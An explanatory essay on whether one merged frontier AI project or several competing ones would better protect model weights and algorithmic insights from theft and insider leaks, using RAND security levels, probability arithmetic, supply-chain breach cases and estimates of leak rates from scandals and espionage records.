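# Information Security with One Frontier AI Project or Several: Weakest Links and Insider Leaks

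## What is being protected, and why the number of projects matters

A frontier AI project is a company or government programme that develops AI systems at the limit of what anyone can currently build. Rival companies, criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to have the secrets these projects hold. Information security means keeping those secrets from people who have no right to them, whether the threat is a hacker abroad or an employee who talks too freely. In the United States, several competing companies run frontier projects. Some people have proposed replacing them with one centralised project, partly to reduce the risk of theft, since a thief needs to succeed against only one of several organisations with equally capable systems. Whether a merger would make theft and leaks less likely depends a good deal on who the thief is and what they want.

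### Weights and insights as targets

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they combine the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive to build. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

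A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training the model. The thief still has to pay for the computers that run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, or basic layout, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

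The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. They fill terabytes, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the whole file. They can query the model through an interface that resists copying, while the file stays on a few guarded servers. A developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves those servers. At one megabyte per second, for example, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to get out, whereas a written description of a training method would take well under a second. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over whether such caps work without crippling legitimate use. Not all developers have kept weights on guarded servers. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some developers' weights still sat on researchers'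 own hardware and laptops, though increasingly they would stay inside data centres.

Algorithmic insights are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study of weights, defines them as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include architectures such as the transformer (the design used in today's language models), ways of refining a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data and whatever the whole field already knows.

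Some insights are too long to memorize, such as a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others take only a few sentences to explain, which makes them harder to protect but no less valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how much an insight matters and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop pointed out that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same insight usually exists in code, internal documents, messages between colleagues and the memories of everyone who worked on it, so securing the code alone does not stop it from leaking in conversation.

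A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model at once, without further research, but gets only that model. Someone who steals an insight still has to build a model, but can apply the insight to one generation after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained this method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have used the method to improve every language model trained afterwards.

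The pace of progress indicates how much algorithmic insights are worth in general. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A state that is short of advanced chips therefore has a particular reason to steal methods, but it still needs enough chips, data and competent engineers to use them, or a buyer who has these. An insight gives an advantage only until others find the same thing, which can take weeks or years.

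Two equally capable companies hold different weights, but a thief who wants any frontier model can steal either set. Their insights overlap only partly. If both companies have discovered a technique, a thief can get it from the less careful one, but robbing one company doesn't expose techniques that only the other knows. So security depends on the least secure company for weights and shared insights, but less so for methods that only one company knows. People matter more for insights than for weights, because anyone who understands a technique can leak it.

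### How strong the attacker is, and what would stop the attack

Whether a project is secure depends on who is attacking it, and most later discussion of this borrows RAND's vocabulary. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and searched the literature for documented attacks. It identified 38 ways someone might steal model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. The experts then judged how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND used these judgements to define five security levels, each a set of measures meant to protect against the matching class of attacker. The feasibility scores only roughly represent the middle of expert opinion, and nobody has tested the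 levels by experiment.

The table shows the two scales side by side. OC stands for operational capacity and SL for security level. The staff, time and money figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Level designed to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
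| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (insiders have far less, but start with access) | $1 million | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations |
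| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The leading states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The same country can therefore fall into either class, depending on how badly it wants the target.

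The higher levels are rightly worded more cautiously. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Anyone who promises SL4 or SL5 for an AI project is therefore promising a level whose requirements specialists dispute.

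RAND also insisted that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if a second copy is badly guarded or an employee takes a bribe. This is a weakest-link argument about a single organisation.

Insiders fit the scale awkwardly. An insider is a person with legitimate access who leaks, steals or is careless, and RAND places insiders in OC3 together with crime syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has no team and little budget but already has access, whereas a syndicate has a team and money but must break in. RAND grouped them because defending against either requires a comparable investment. A project at SL3 has still not dealt with every insider threat, because each class on the scale includes the capacities of those below it, and RAND's routes of attack include bribery, extortion and placing a candidate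 in a job. A leading state can therefore recruit an employee, or send one, and support that person with all its other resources.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and drew up a parallel set of levels for insights. They consider such planted employees difficult to detect even at the fourth level, where the main protection is to divide secrets into compartments so that no one person can reach them all. The experts at their workshop worried most about human intelligence, meaning espionage that works through people.

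### A single project and the realistic alternative

"Single project" here means one centralised programme that replaces the competing frontier projects of the United States and its allies. The idea drew attention in 2024 with calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay by the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, defines centralising as either merging all the existing projects or closing every one except the leader. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work.) Both routes would need substantial involvement by the US government, up to effective nationalisation, though Davidson and Hadshar thought milder forms more likely. By "western" they mostly meant American, since they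 saw no plausible developer of AGI outside the United States and China. They counted London-based Google DeepMind as effectively a US company because most of its data centres are in the United States.

Davidson used "centralisation" only for a world in which a single project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He disagreed with a reader who argued that regulation strict enough to decide who may train which models, and how, already amounts to centralisation. Under his definition, several companies that must meet security standards, or ask permission before a new training run, still count as several projects.

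The realistic alternative to a single project is a handful of companies under some degree of government supervision. Davidson and Hadshar mention defence contracts and public-private partnerships as ways for a government to become deeply involved without merging projects. A government could also provide security to private companies directly, or set high standards and leave the companies to meet them. Showing that a single project would be safer than today's companies left to themselves therefore doesn't show that it would be safer than companies under government supervision.

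### How the dispute arose

Davidson and Hadshar published their essay in December 2024 as a rough research note, and security was only one of its subjects. Other things being equal, they expected a single merged project to be more secure than several. There would be fewer security systems that could fail, and the merged project would have more money to spend on protection and closer access to the government's expertise.

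They doubted that other things would be equal. A single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. It might also grow so large that its attack surface, the systems, places and people through which someone could reach a secret, exceeded that of the separate companies combined. And the government might manage to bring several projects up to a good standard of security anyway. They concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would have a stronger motive to steal them, so the net effect was unclear. They tentatively judged against centralising because they worried about the concentration of power. They conceded that security might overturn this judgement if one project could be protected well enough and several could not, but said they were not experts on the point.

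The essay also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. A reader there rejected Davidson and Hadshar's verdict of "unclear" with two arguments. The reader argued first that several projects could never be nearly as secure as one, since "the overall security ends up being that of the weakest link", and second that the more projects have a given capability, the more people can give it away, either by talking or by being spies.

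Hadshar replied to both points. She agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, though she found this less obvious than her critic did. But she thought the relevant question was whether several projects could be secure enough, given the risks and how much risk one is prepared to accept. She was fairly optimistic about this, and expected that the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. She also doubted that a merger would reduce the number of people involved. She thought that if the United States centralised AI development, it would most likely do so to beat China, and would devote a great deal of money and a great many people to it.

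## How risk adds up when several projects hold the same secret

A critic of Davidson and Hadshar said on LessWrong that several projects are together only as secure as the weakest of them. This is true if a thief gets one attempt and knows which project is weakest, because the chance of theft is then the chance that its defences fail. But if the thief can attack every project, the rule understates the danger, because the stronger projects' defences sometimes fail too.

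### One attempt or many

Suppose that several projects hold the same secret, or secrets that are equally useful to a thief, such as the weights of equally capable models. Let p₁ be the chance that thieves succeed against the first project within a year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to pₙ. The secret survives the year only if every project keeps it. If success against one project makes success against the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all keep it is the product of their separate chances. So:

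Chance of losing the secret = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If four projects each run a 5% risk of losing the secret in a given year, the chance that all four keep it is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The chance that at least one loses it is therefore 18.5%, nearly four times the risk of one project with the same defences. Adding the four risks would give 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which thieves steal from two projects.

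If an attacker has only one attempt, the best choice is the project with the largest p, and the other projects don't affect the calculation. The table compares the two cases.

| Projects and their separate risks | One attack, aimed at the weakest | Attacks on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One at 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four at 5% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Two at 5% and one at 20% | 20% | 27.8% |
| Three at 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
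| Four at about 1.3% | 1.3% | 5% |

These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, since RAND's feasibility scores do not translate into a yearly chance of theft.

The second row matters most for the dispute over merging. If all four projects are equally well defended, merging them doesn't reduce the risk from a thief with one attempt, unless the merged project is better defended than the four were. Against thieves who attack every project, merging cuts the risk from 18.5% to 5% even if the defences stay the same.

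In the row with one bad project, most of the risk comes from that project. Raising it to the standard of the others would cut the total from 27.8% to 14.3%, whereas making the two good projects perfectly secure would only cut it to 20%. Closing the bad project would cut the total to just under 10%. Merging all three would leave a risk between 5% and 20%, depending on which project's defences the merged project kept.

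The last row shows that four projects are together as safe as one project with a 5% risk only if each reduces its own risk to about 1.3%, roughly a quarter as much. Hadshar's test, whether several projects could be secure enough, is less demanding. If a government could accept a 10% chance of loss overall, each of the four could run a risk of 2.6%.

The right-hand column fits this class of attack. By RAND's estimates, attacking each of four projects once would take less than 4% of the OC4 operations that a leading state can run in a year, so the state has little reason to choose between them. The column's figures may still be too low, since more than one state can attack and each can try again. RAND warns that its scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many. Over three years, a yearly risk of 5% per project grows to 14% for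 one project and 46% for four, if the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last.

A state has only a handful of OC5 operations to use across all its top-priority targets, including frontier AI. If it uses one on AI, it will attack a single project, so the middle column applies. The figures in that column also assume that the attacker knows which project is weakest. A state that chose at random among the three projects in the third row would succeed 10% of the time instead of 20%, although it could use cheaper operations to find the weakest one first. A state that thought AI important enough might use two OC5 operations. Attacking the two weakest projects in that row would succeed 24% of the time.

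So having more projects increases the risk from ordinary state espionage, while the risk from a top-priority operation depends largely on how secure the least secure project is. These calculations assume that the effort against each project stays the same however many projects there are, but thieves with only one target might concentrate on it all the effort they would have spread over four.

### City walls

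Economists have studied a similar problem, how much effort people put into protection. Jack Hirshleifer set out the main cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's work. Each participant chooses how much effort to make, and the chance that the system works depends on how those efforts combine.

Varian uses city walls to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can determine security. If a city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, the total effort counts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will come over its lowest point, the smallest effort counts, and this is a weakest-link case. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the greatest effort counts, and this is a best-shot case.

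The security of several AI projects can depend on the weakest project, on their combined effort, or on the best project. If the projects have equally capable models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. But when they look for flaws in software they all use and share what they find, their efforts add up. And if one project designs hardware that makes weights harder to copy and lets the others use it, only the best design counts. Extra projects make the secret harder to guard, but they can help develop new ways to guard it.

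Varian also finds that adding participants makes a system more reliable in the total-effort case and less reliable in the weakest-link case. In his model, participants value protection equally but differ in how much it costs them to provide. The participant with the lowest cost sets the level of protection in the total-effort case. In the weakest-link case, the participant with the highest cost sets it, because nobody gains by providing more protection than the participant who provides the least. As the number of participants grows, the lowest cost among them tends to fall and the highest tends to rise.

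Varian finds, however, that if the participants are identical, their number makes no difference to a weakest-link system. His result differs from the 18.5% risk for four identical projects because his model has only one chance of failure, which depends on the lowest effort, while the product formula assumes a separate attack on each project. Varian's weakest-link case therefore matches the thief with one well-aimed attempt, against whom several identical projects are no worse than one.

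Real projects differ in how secure they are, though, so the number of projects matters even if a thief has only one attempt. Suppose each project has a one-in-five chance of being badly run, with a 20% risk of theft, and otherwise has a 5% risk. A single project then has an average risk of 8%. With four projects, the chance that at least one is badly run is 59%, and a thief who can identify the weakest project succeeds 13.9% of the time on average. A government that kept four projects could reduce this risk by making sure none was badly run, even if it didn't improve the best ones.

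Protection also takes more effort in a weakest-link system, because everyone has to contribute. Varian shows that even participants who coordinate perfectly should accept a lower chance of success than in the total-effort case. Companies acting on their own may protect the secret less than they would if they coordinated perfectly, since each bears only part of the harm from a theft.

The product formula lies between the extremes. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule as the extreme form of a broader "weaker-link" family. In a pure weakest-link system, improving a strong participant achieves nothing. Under the product formula, if two projects each have a 5% risk and a third has a 20% risk, cutting the third project's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.90 points, and cutting either of the others' by one point lowers it by 0.76. The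 weakest project deserves attention first, especially if its remaining flaws are cheap to fix, but spending money on the others also lowers the total risk.

### When projects fail together

The formula holds only if the projects fail independently, but in practice they share suppliers and software. If two projects rent computers from the same cloud company, a thief who gets deep enough into that company's systems may reach both. A hidden flaw in a widely used chip or program could also expose both.

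Each project's risk has two parts. The first, c, is the chance that a flaw in something shared exposes every project at once. The second, r, is the chance that a project fails independently of the others if no shared flaw exposes them all. The chance that thieves get the secret from at least one of n projects is then 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − r)ⁿ. In the next table, each project's total risk stays at 5% while the shared portion varies.

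| Shared part of each project's 5% risk | At least one of four projects robbed | All four robbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | about 1 in 160,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 13.5% | about 2% |
| 4 percentage points | 7.9% | about 4% |
| All of it | 5% | 5% |

The more risk the projects share, the less a merger reduces the total risk. A merged project that kept the same suppliers would keep the shared risk and remove only the risk of separate failures. With four percentage points of risk shared, merging would cut the total from 7.9% to 5%, compared with a cut from 18.5% to 5% when nothing is shared.

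The table assumes that shared risk replaces separate risk, but a new shared supplier may instead add to the existing risk. If the supplier adds a 2% risk on top of each project's existing 5%, the chance of loss rises from 18.5% to 20.2% for four projects and from 5% to 6.9% for one. A shared failure is also more damaging. Once a thief has stolen a secret that all four projects hold, stealing it again from the other three gains little. But each project also has methods that the others don't know, and a shared flaw can expose all of those at once.

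Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, when intruders breached Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to produce training data for AI companies. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers, so a single breach could expose the training recipes of four direct competitors. The breach began with Trivy, a free security scanner. A group called TeamPCP compromised it and used it to steal the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to AI models. On 27 March the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which compromised Mercor even though they were available for only forty minutes.

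Another hacking group, Lapsus$, then offered for sale what it said was Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code and about three terabytes of recorded interviews. According to Clubic, the AI companies worried most about their labelling rules, data selection criteria and training strategies. These are algorithmic insights that a supplier held outside the companies' own defences. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

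It is uncertain how much the thieves learned. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor confirmed the breach and its link to LiteLLM, but did not confirm that the samples were authentic or say how much was stolen. The company also did not comment on reports that the intruders had accessed information about its customers' confidential projects. The case shows that four frontier developers relied on one supplier whose defences failed, but not that all four lost important secrets.

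Attackers got in through the same program again a few months later. In May 2026, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing a master key. They removed the file but never cancelled the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and distribute a version that stole users' credentials. People downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could reach. The earlier attack, in March, may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations (Ofonagoro, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*). These accounts describe stolen credentials and training material, not stolen model weights,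 which a careful developer keeps behind further barriers.

States have a particular reason to look for flaws in software that almost everyone uses. RAND distinguishes these from flaws in one target's systems. They are harder to find, but a state that has found one can use it in operation after operation with very little extra effort. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and capable attackers often know of such flaws years before anyone reports them. But every use of a flaw risks revealing it. If one project notices the attack and warns the others in time, they can fix it and reduce the thief's chances against them.

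Uncertainty about the attacker also makes the projects' risks correlated. Suppose the 5% figure reflects a one-in-ten chance that some state has methods good enough to beat any project half the time, and a nine-in-ten chance that no state has them. The risk for one project is still 5%, but for four it is 9.4%, about half of what the simple formula gives. The dispute among RAND's experts about the top of the scale has the same effect. The number of projects matters little if SL3 is enough to stop anyone, because several projects at that level are then nearly as safe as one, or if nothing can seriously obstruct an OC5 operation, because one project is then nearly as exposed as several. It matters most if the risk per project is between these extremes. At 37% per project, for example, an attacker who tries all four has an 84% chance of succeeding against at least one.

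### Which projects count as links

In the formula, n is the number of projects that hold a given secret, so it varies by secret. A badly defended project adds risk only for the secrets it holds. Suppose the project with a 20% risk is also half a year behind the two with a 5% risk. Thieves who robbed it would get a model like those the leaders had half a year ago. The risk of theft is just under 10% for the newest weights, which only the two leaders hold, and 27.8% for the older generation, which all three projects hold. However, a project with mediocre models may still know a training method that the leaders use, and it then counts in full toward the risk of that method leaking.

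Some models are not worth stealing. Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and RAND excludes these from its study because there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies. A thief would also gain little by taking a secret model that is no better than a public one. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives a rough idea of how long a frontier model's weights are worth guarding.

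In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were two to six months behind when they came out. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI reports a similar lag, averaging four months between January and May 2026.

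*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would gain.

The gap is also larger for hacking, one of the abilities that governments would most like to keep from thieves. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open and closed models on individual hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open models' lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026)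 found a lag at the upper end of AISI's July range.

A measure of how far open models lag on average can miss a skill that none of them has. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in July 2026 that measured how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. A project whose model could do this still had a capability to protect, even if open models equalled it at most other work.

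The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November 2026 that it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making it harder to train other models on the outputs of their own. On another index, the article gave scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. So a thief who wants any model better than the public ones can choose among at least four American companies, but has fewer targets if only the best model will do.

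If weights are worth guarding for only about six months, the risk to any one generation of models is lower than the yearly figures. A yearly risk of 5% per project is about 2.5% over half a year, so the chance that at least one of four projects loses its weights in that time is just under 10%. But the projects keep producing new models, so the chance that thieves get a current model at some point in the year is still 18.5%.

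All these measurements compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A thief inside a company's network could take its newest unreleased model, which would stay ahead of the open ones for longer. For a state with its own AI companies, the gain from a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best model those companies have, released or not. If their best model is better than any they have released, the state would gain less than the open-weight gap implies.

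## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know

The LessWrong reader's second argument is that with several projects, more people could leak a secret. This does not always favour a merger, because the number of people who know a given secret in a single project could be smaller or much larger than the total across several companies.

### Counting people instead of projects

Suppose that n people know a secret and that each leaks it at an average rate of q a year, independently of the others. Over t years one should expect qnt leaks on average. If leaks come at random times, the chance that there are none is exp(−qnt), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. So:

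Chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−qnt)

This formula has the same form as the one for several projects. The chance that one person keeps the secret for t years is exp(−qt), so the chance that all n people keep it is exp(−qnt), if they act independently. While the total risk of a leak is small, doubling the number of people roughly doubles it.

Hadshar gave a toy example in reply to another reader, who expected a merger to shrink the attack surface. In it, the government merges three companies with 100 employees each and expands them into a project with 1,000 staff. The table applies the formula to her example, with q set at 1 in 10,000 only for illustration.

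| Who knows the secret | People | Leak within one year | Leak within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at one company | 100 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Everyone at all three companies | 300 | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| Everyone in the merged project | 1,000 | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| A restricted group in the merged project | 150 | 1.5% | 7.2% |

The formula does not include the number of organisations, so the risk would stay at 3% if the three companies merged and hired nobody. Hadshar's merged project is three times as likely to leak as the three companies because it grows. If it told only 150 of its 1,000 staff the secret, it would be half as likely to leak as the three companies.

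The last row makes the merged project look slightly better than it should, since separate companies can restrict a secret too. If each of the three told only 15 of its 100 employees, 45 people would know and the yearly risk would be under half a percent. A merger can still reduce the number who know by avoiding duplication. If it takes 50 people to build and run a system that uses some secret method, three companies need 150 people between them, while a single project may need only 50. The single project loses that advantage if it puts 200 people on the job because it can afford to.

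Hadshar's critic reasonably argued that, for a fixed amount of total resources, one project has less to defend. For example, it must check one set of software libraries rather than three slightly different sets. The essay for Forethought accepts that the number of security systems grows with the number of projects, while the numbers of people and buildings grow with total size. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a merger would bring in people the companies would not have hired anyway. If the three companies were going to reach 1,000 staff without merging, the merger adds nothing to the risk.

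So far, the example has concerned a secret that every company already has. A technique that only one company has discovered is known to 100 people and has a 1% chance of leaking each year. If the companies merge and pool their techniques, that chance rises to 3% with the original staff and to 9.5% with a staff of 1,000. Pooling also makes each leak worse, because a single employee can then give away what all three companies had found.

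Some people are more likely to leak than others, and the formula can account for this by adding up each person's rate instead of multiplying one rate by n. Suppose a project has 1,000 people, of whom 990 leak at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year and ten at a rate of 1 in 100. The yearly risk of a leak is 10.4%, and the ten account for about nine-tenths of it. Without them it would be 1%. A project that could identify the few risky people would therefore gain more from removing them than from halving its staff, but identifying them is difficult.

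### How long groups have kept secrets

Everything above depends on q, and there is little evidence about it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate such a rate from three real scandals that insiders had exposed. He wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, could be true given how many people would have had to keep quiet. The scandals were PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

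For each scandal, Grimes estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret lasted. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards to a leak rate per person.

| Scandal | People who could have known | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
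| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts, which produce low rates. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and he thought that far fewer knew of the programme. If only 300 did, the rate would be a hundred times higher, about 4 in 10,000. The illustrative 1 in 10,000 lies within his range, but the range is too wide to give that figure much support. At his lowest rate, Hadshar's three companies have a yearly risk of 0.1% and her merged project 0.4%, a difference that hardly matters. At his highest rate, the risks are 7.1% and 21.7%.

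Grimes calculated that, at the lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 people could keep one for ten years. At the highest rate, the five-year limit would be 42 people.

Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above. He put the expected number of leaks per year at 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the yearly chance that one person leaks and N is the number of people, so it can never exceed one. The cap makes little difference for 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000 (9.1% instead of 9.5%), but it matters more for very large groups. NASA employed 411,000 people at its peak in 1965, and by Grimes's formula a faked moon landing would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. Without the cap, the figure is 1.8 years.

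Readers of the journal found a worse problem within days. A commenter using the name nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that, for groups whose size changes, for instance because members die, Grimes had applied the leak rate at the end of the period to the whole period. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because a leaked secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction* by adding up the changing rate over time. His results for groups of constant size, including the rates in the table, did not change.

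Another objection in the same discussion is more serious for any use of his rates here. Martin Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases, one of them more than fifty times the others, and Richard Tol likewise thought the observations too few to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of an argument against faked moon landings, where a low rate is the cautious choice, but someone deciding how many people to trust with a secret would be cautious to assume a high one. The evidence has not grown much since. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected equation but took the leak rate from his earlier work.

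All three secrets Grimes studied had come out. Leaving out secrets that people kept tends to make the estimated leak rate too high. Grimes accepted that this was possible, though he expected his generous headcounts to outweigh it. In each case, the person who revealed the secret was also exposing conduct that seemed wrong to them. Few people would have that reason to reveal a trick for training language models more cheaply, but many would have a reason to sell it or take it to their next job.

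### Known spies among people with clearances

Espionage cases provide a larger sample and a different kind of leaker. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), written for a research centre of the US Defense Department, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. Of these, 67 began between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. Twenty-nine of the 67 held no security clearance (official permission to see classified information) when they began, and the status of one is unknown. The remaining 37 held clearances, which is about 1.4 a year.

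They came from a very large population. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* puts the number of cleared government employees and contractors at 4,249,053 in 2015, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. Many of these cleared people had no access to secrets. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists 4,243,937 people eligible for access in October 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had it.

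Dividing 1.4 spies a year by the first of these populations gives a yearly rate of about 1 in 3 million people, and dividing by the last gives about 1 in 2 million. These estimates are crude because the cleared population changed over the period, but a better denominator would not change the order of magnitude. They are some 200 to 300 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 used above, and well below even Grimes's lowest estimate. At these rates, Hadshar's merged project of 1,000 people would have a yearly risk of at most 0.05%.

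A wider definition raises the figure. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil for states or for commercial gain between 1990 and 2019, about 50 a year. Its count includes spying on private organisations as well as on the government, so there is no obvious population to divide it by. Even if we wrongly treated all these spies as clearance holders, the rate would be about 1 in 86,000 a year.

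Lists of known spies are incomplete, however. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the authorities have not made public, and still more that nobody has discovered. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, but the American public learned of it only in 2013, when prosecutors unsealed her indictment, so a public count made in 2000 would have missed her. Such lists tend to undercount spies in the most recent years, because those cases have had the least time to come out.

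The same delay affects Herbig's finding that long spying careers became less common. Of those who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or longer, compared with 18% of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig calls this heartening for counterespionage, and it may be, but part of the decline may come from long careers that had not yet ended, since someone who began in 2012 and was still undiscovered in 2015 could not appear in the data.

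Undetected spies could raise the true rate from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 10,000 only if investigators missed about 299 of every 300, which seems too pessimistic for clearance holders as a whole. There are better reasons to doubt that their rate applies to an AI company. Millions of clearance holders know nothing that a foreign state would try hard to get, but several states want what an engineer with access to a frontier model's weights knows. Clearance holders have also passed a background investigation, and many are still being checked. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency had about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in the 2025 financial year. A list of spies also leaves out the careless remarks and unprosecuted leaks that a company would count as losses.

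The count of 67 recent offenders, however, overstates the number of known leaks that reached someone who could use them. The authorities intercepted 19 of the 67 before they passed anything on, and several of these 19 had only ever dealt with undercover FBI agents.

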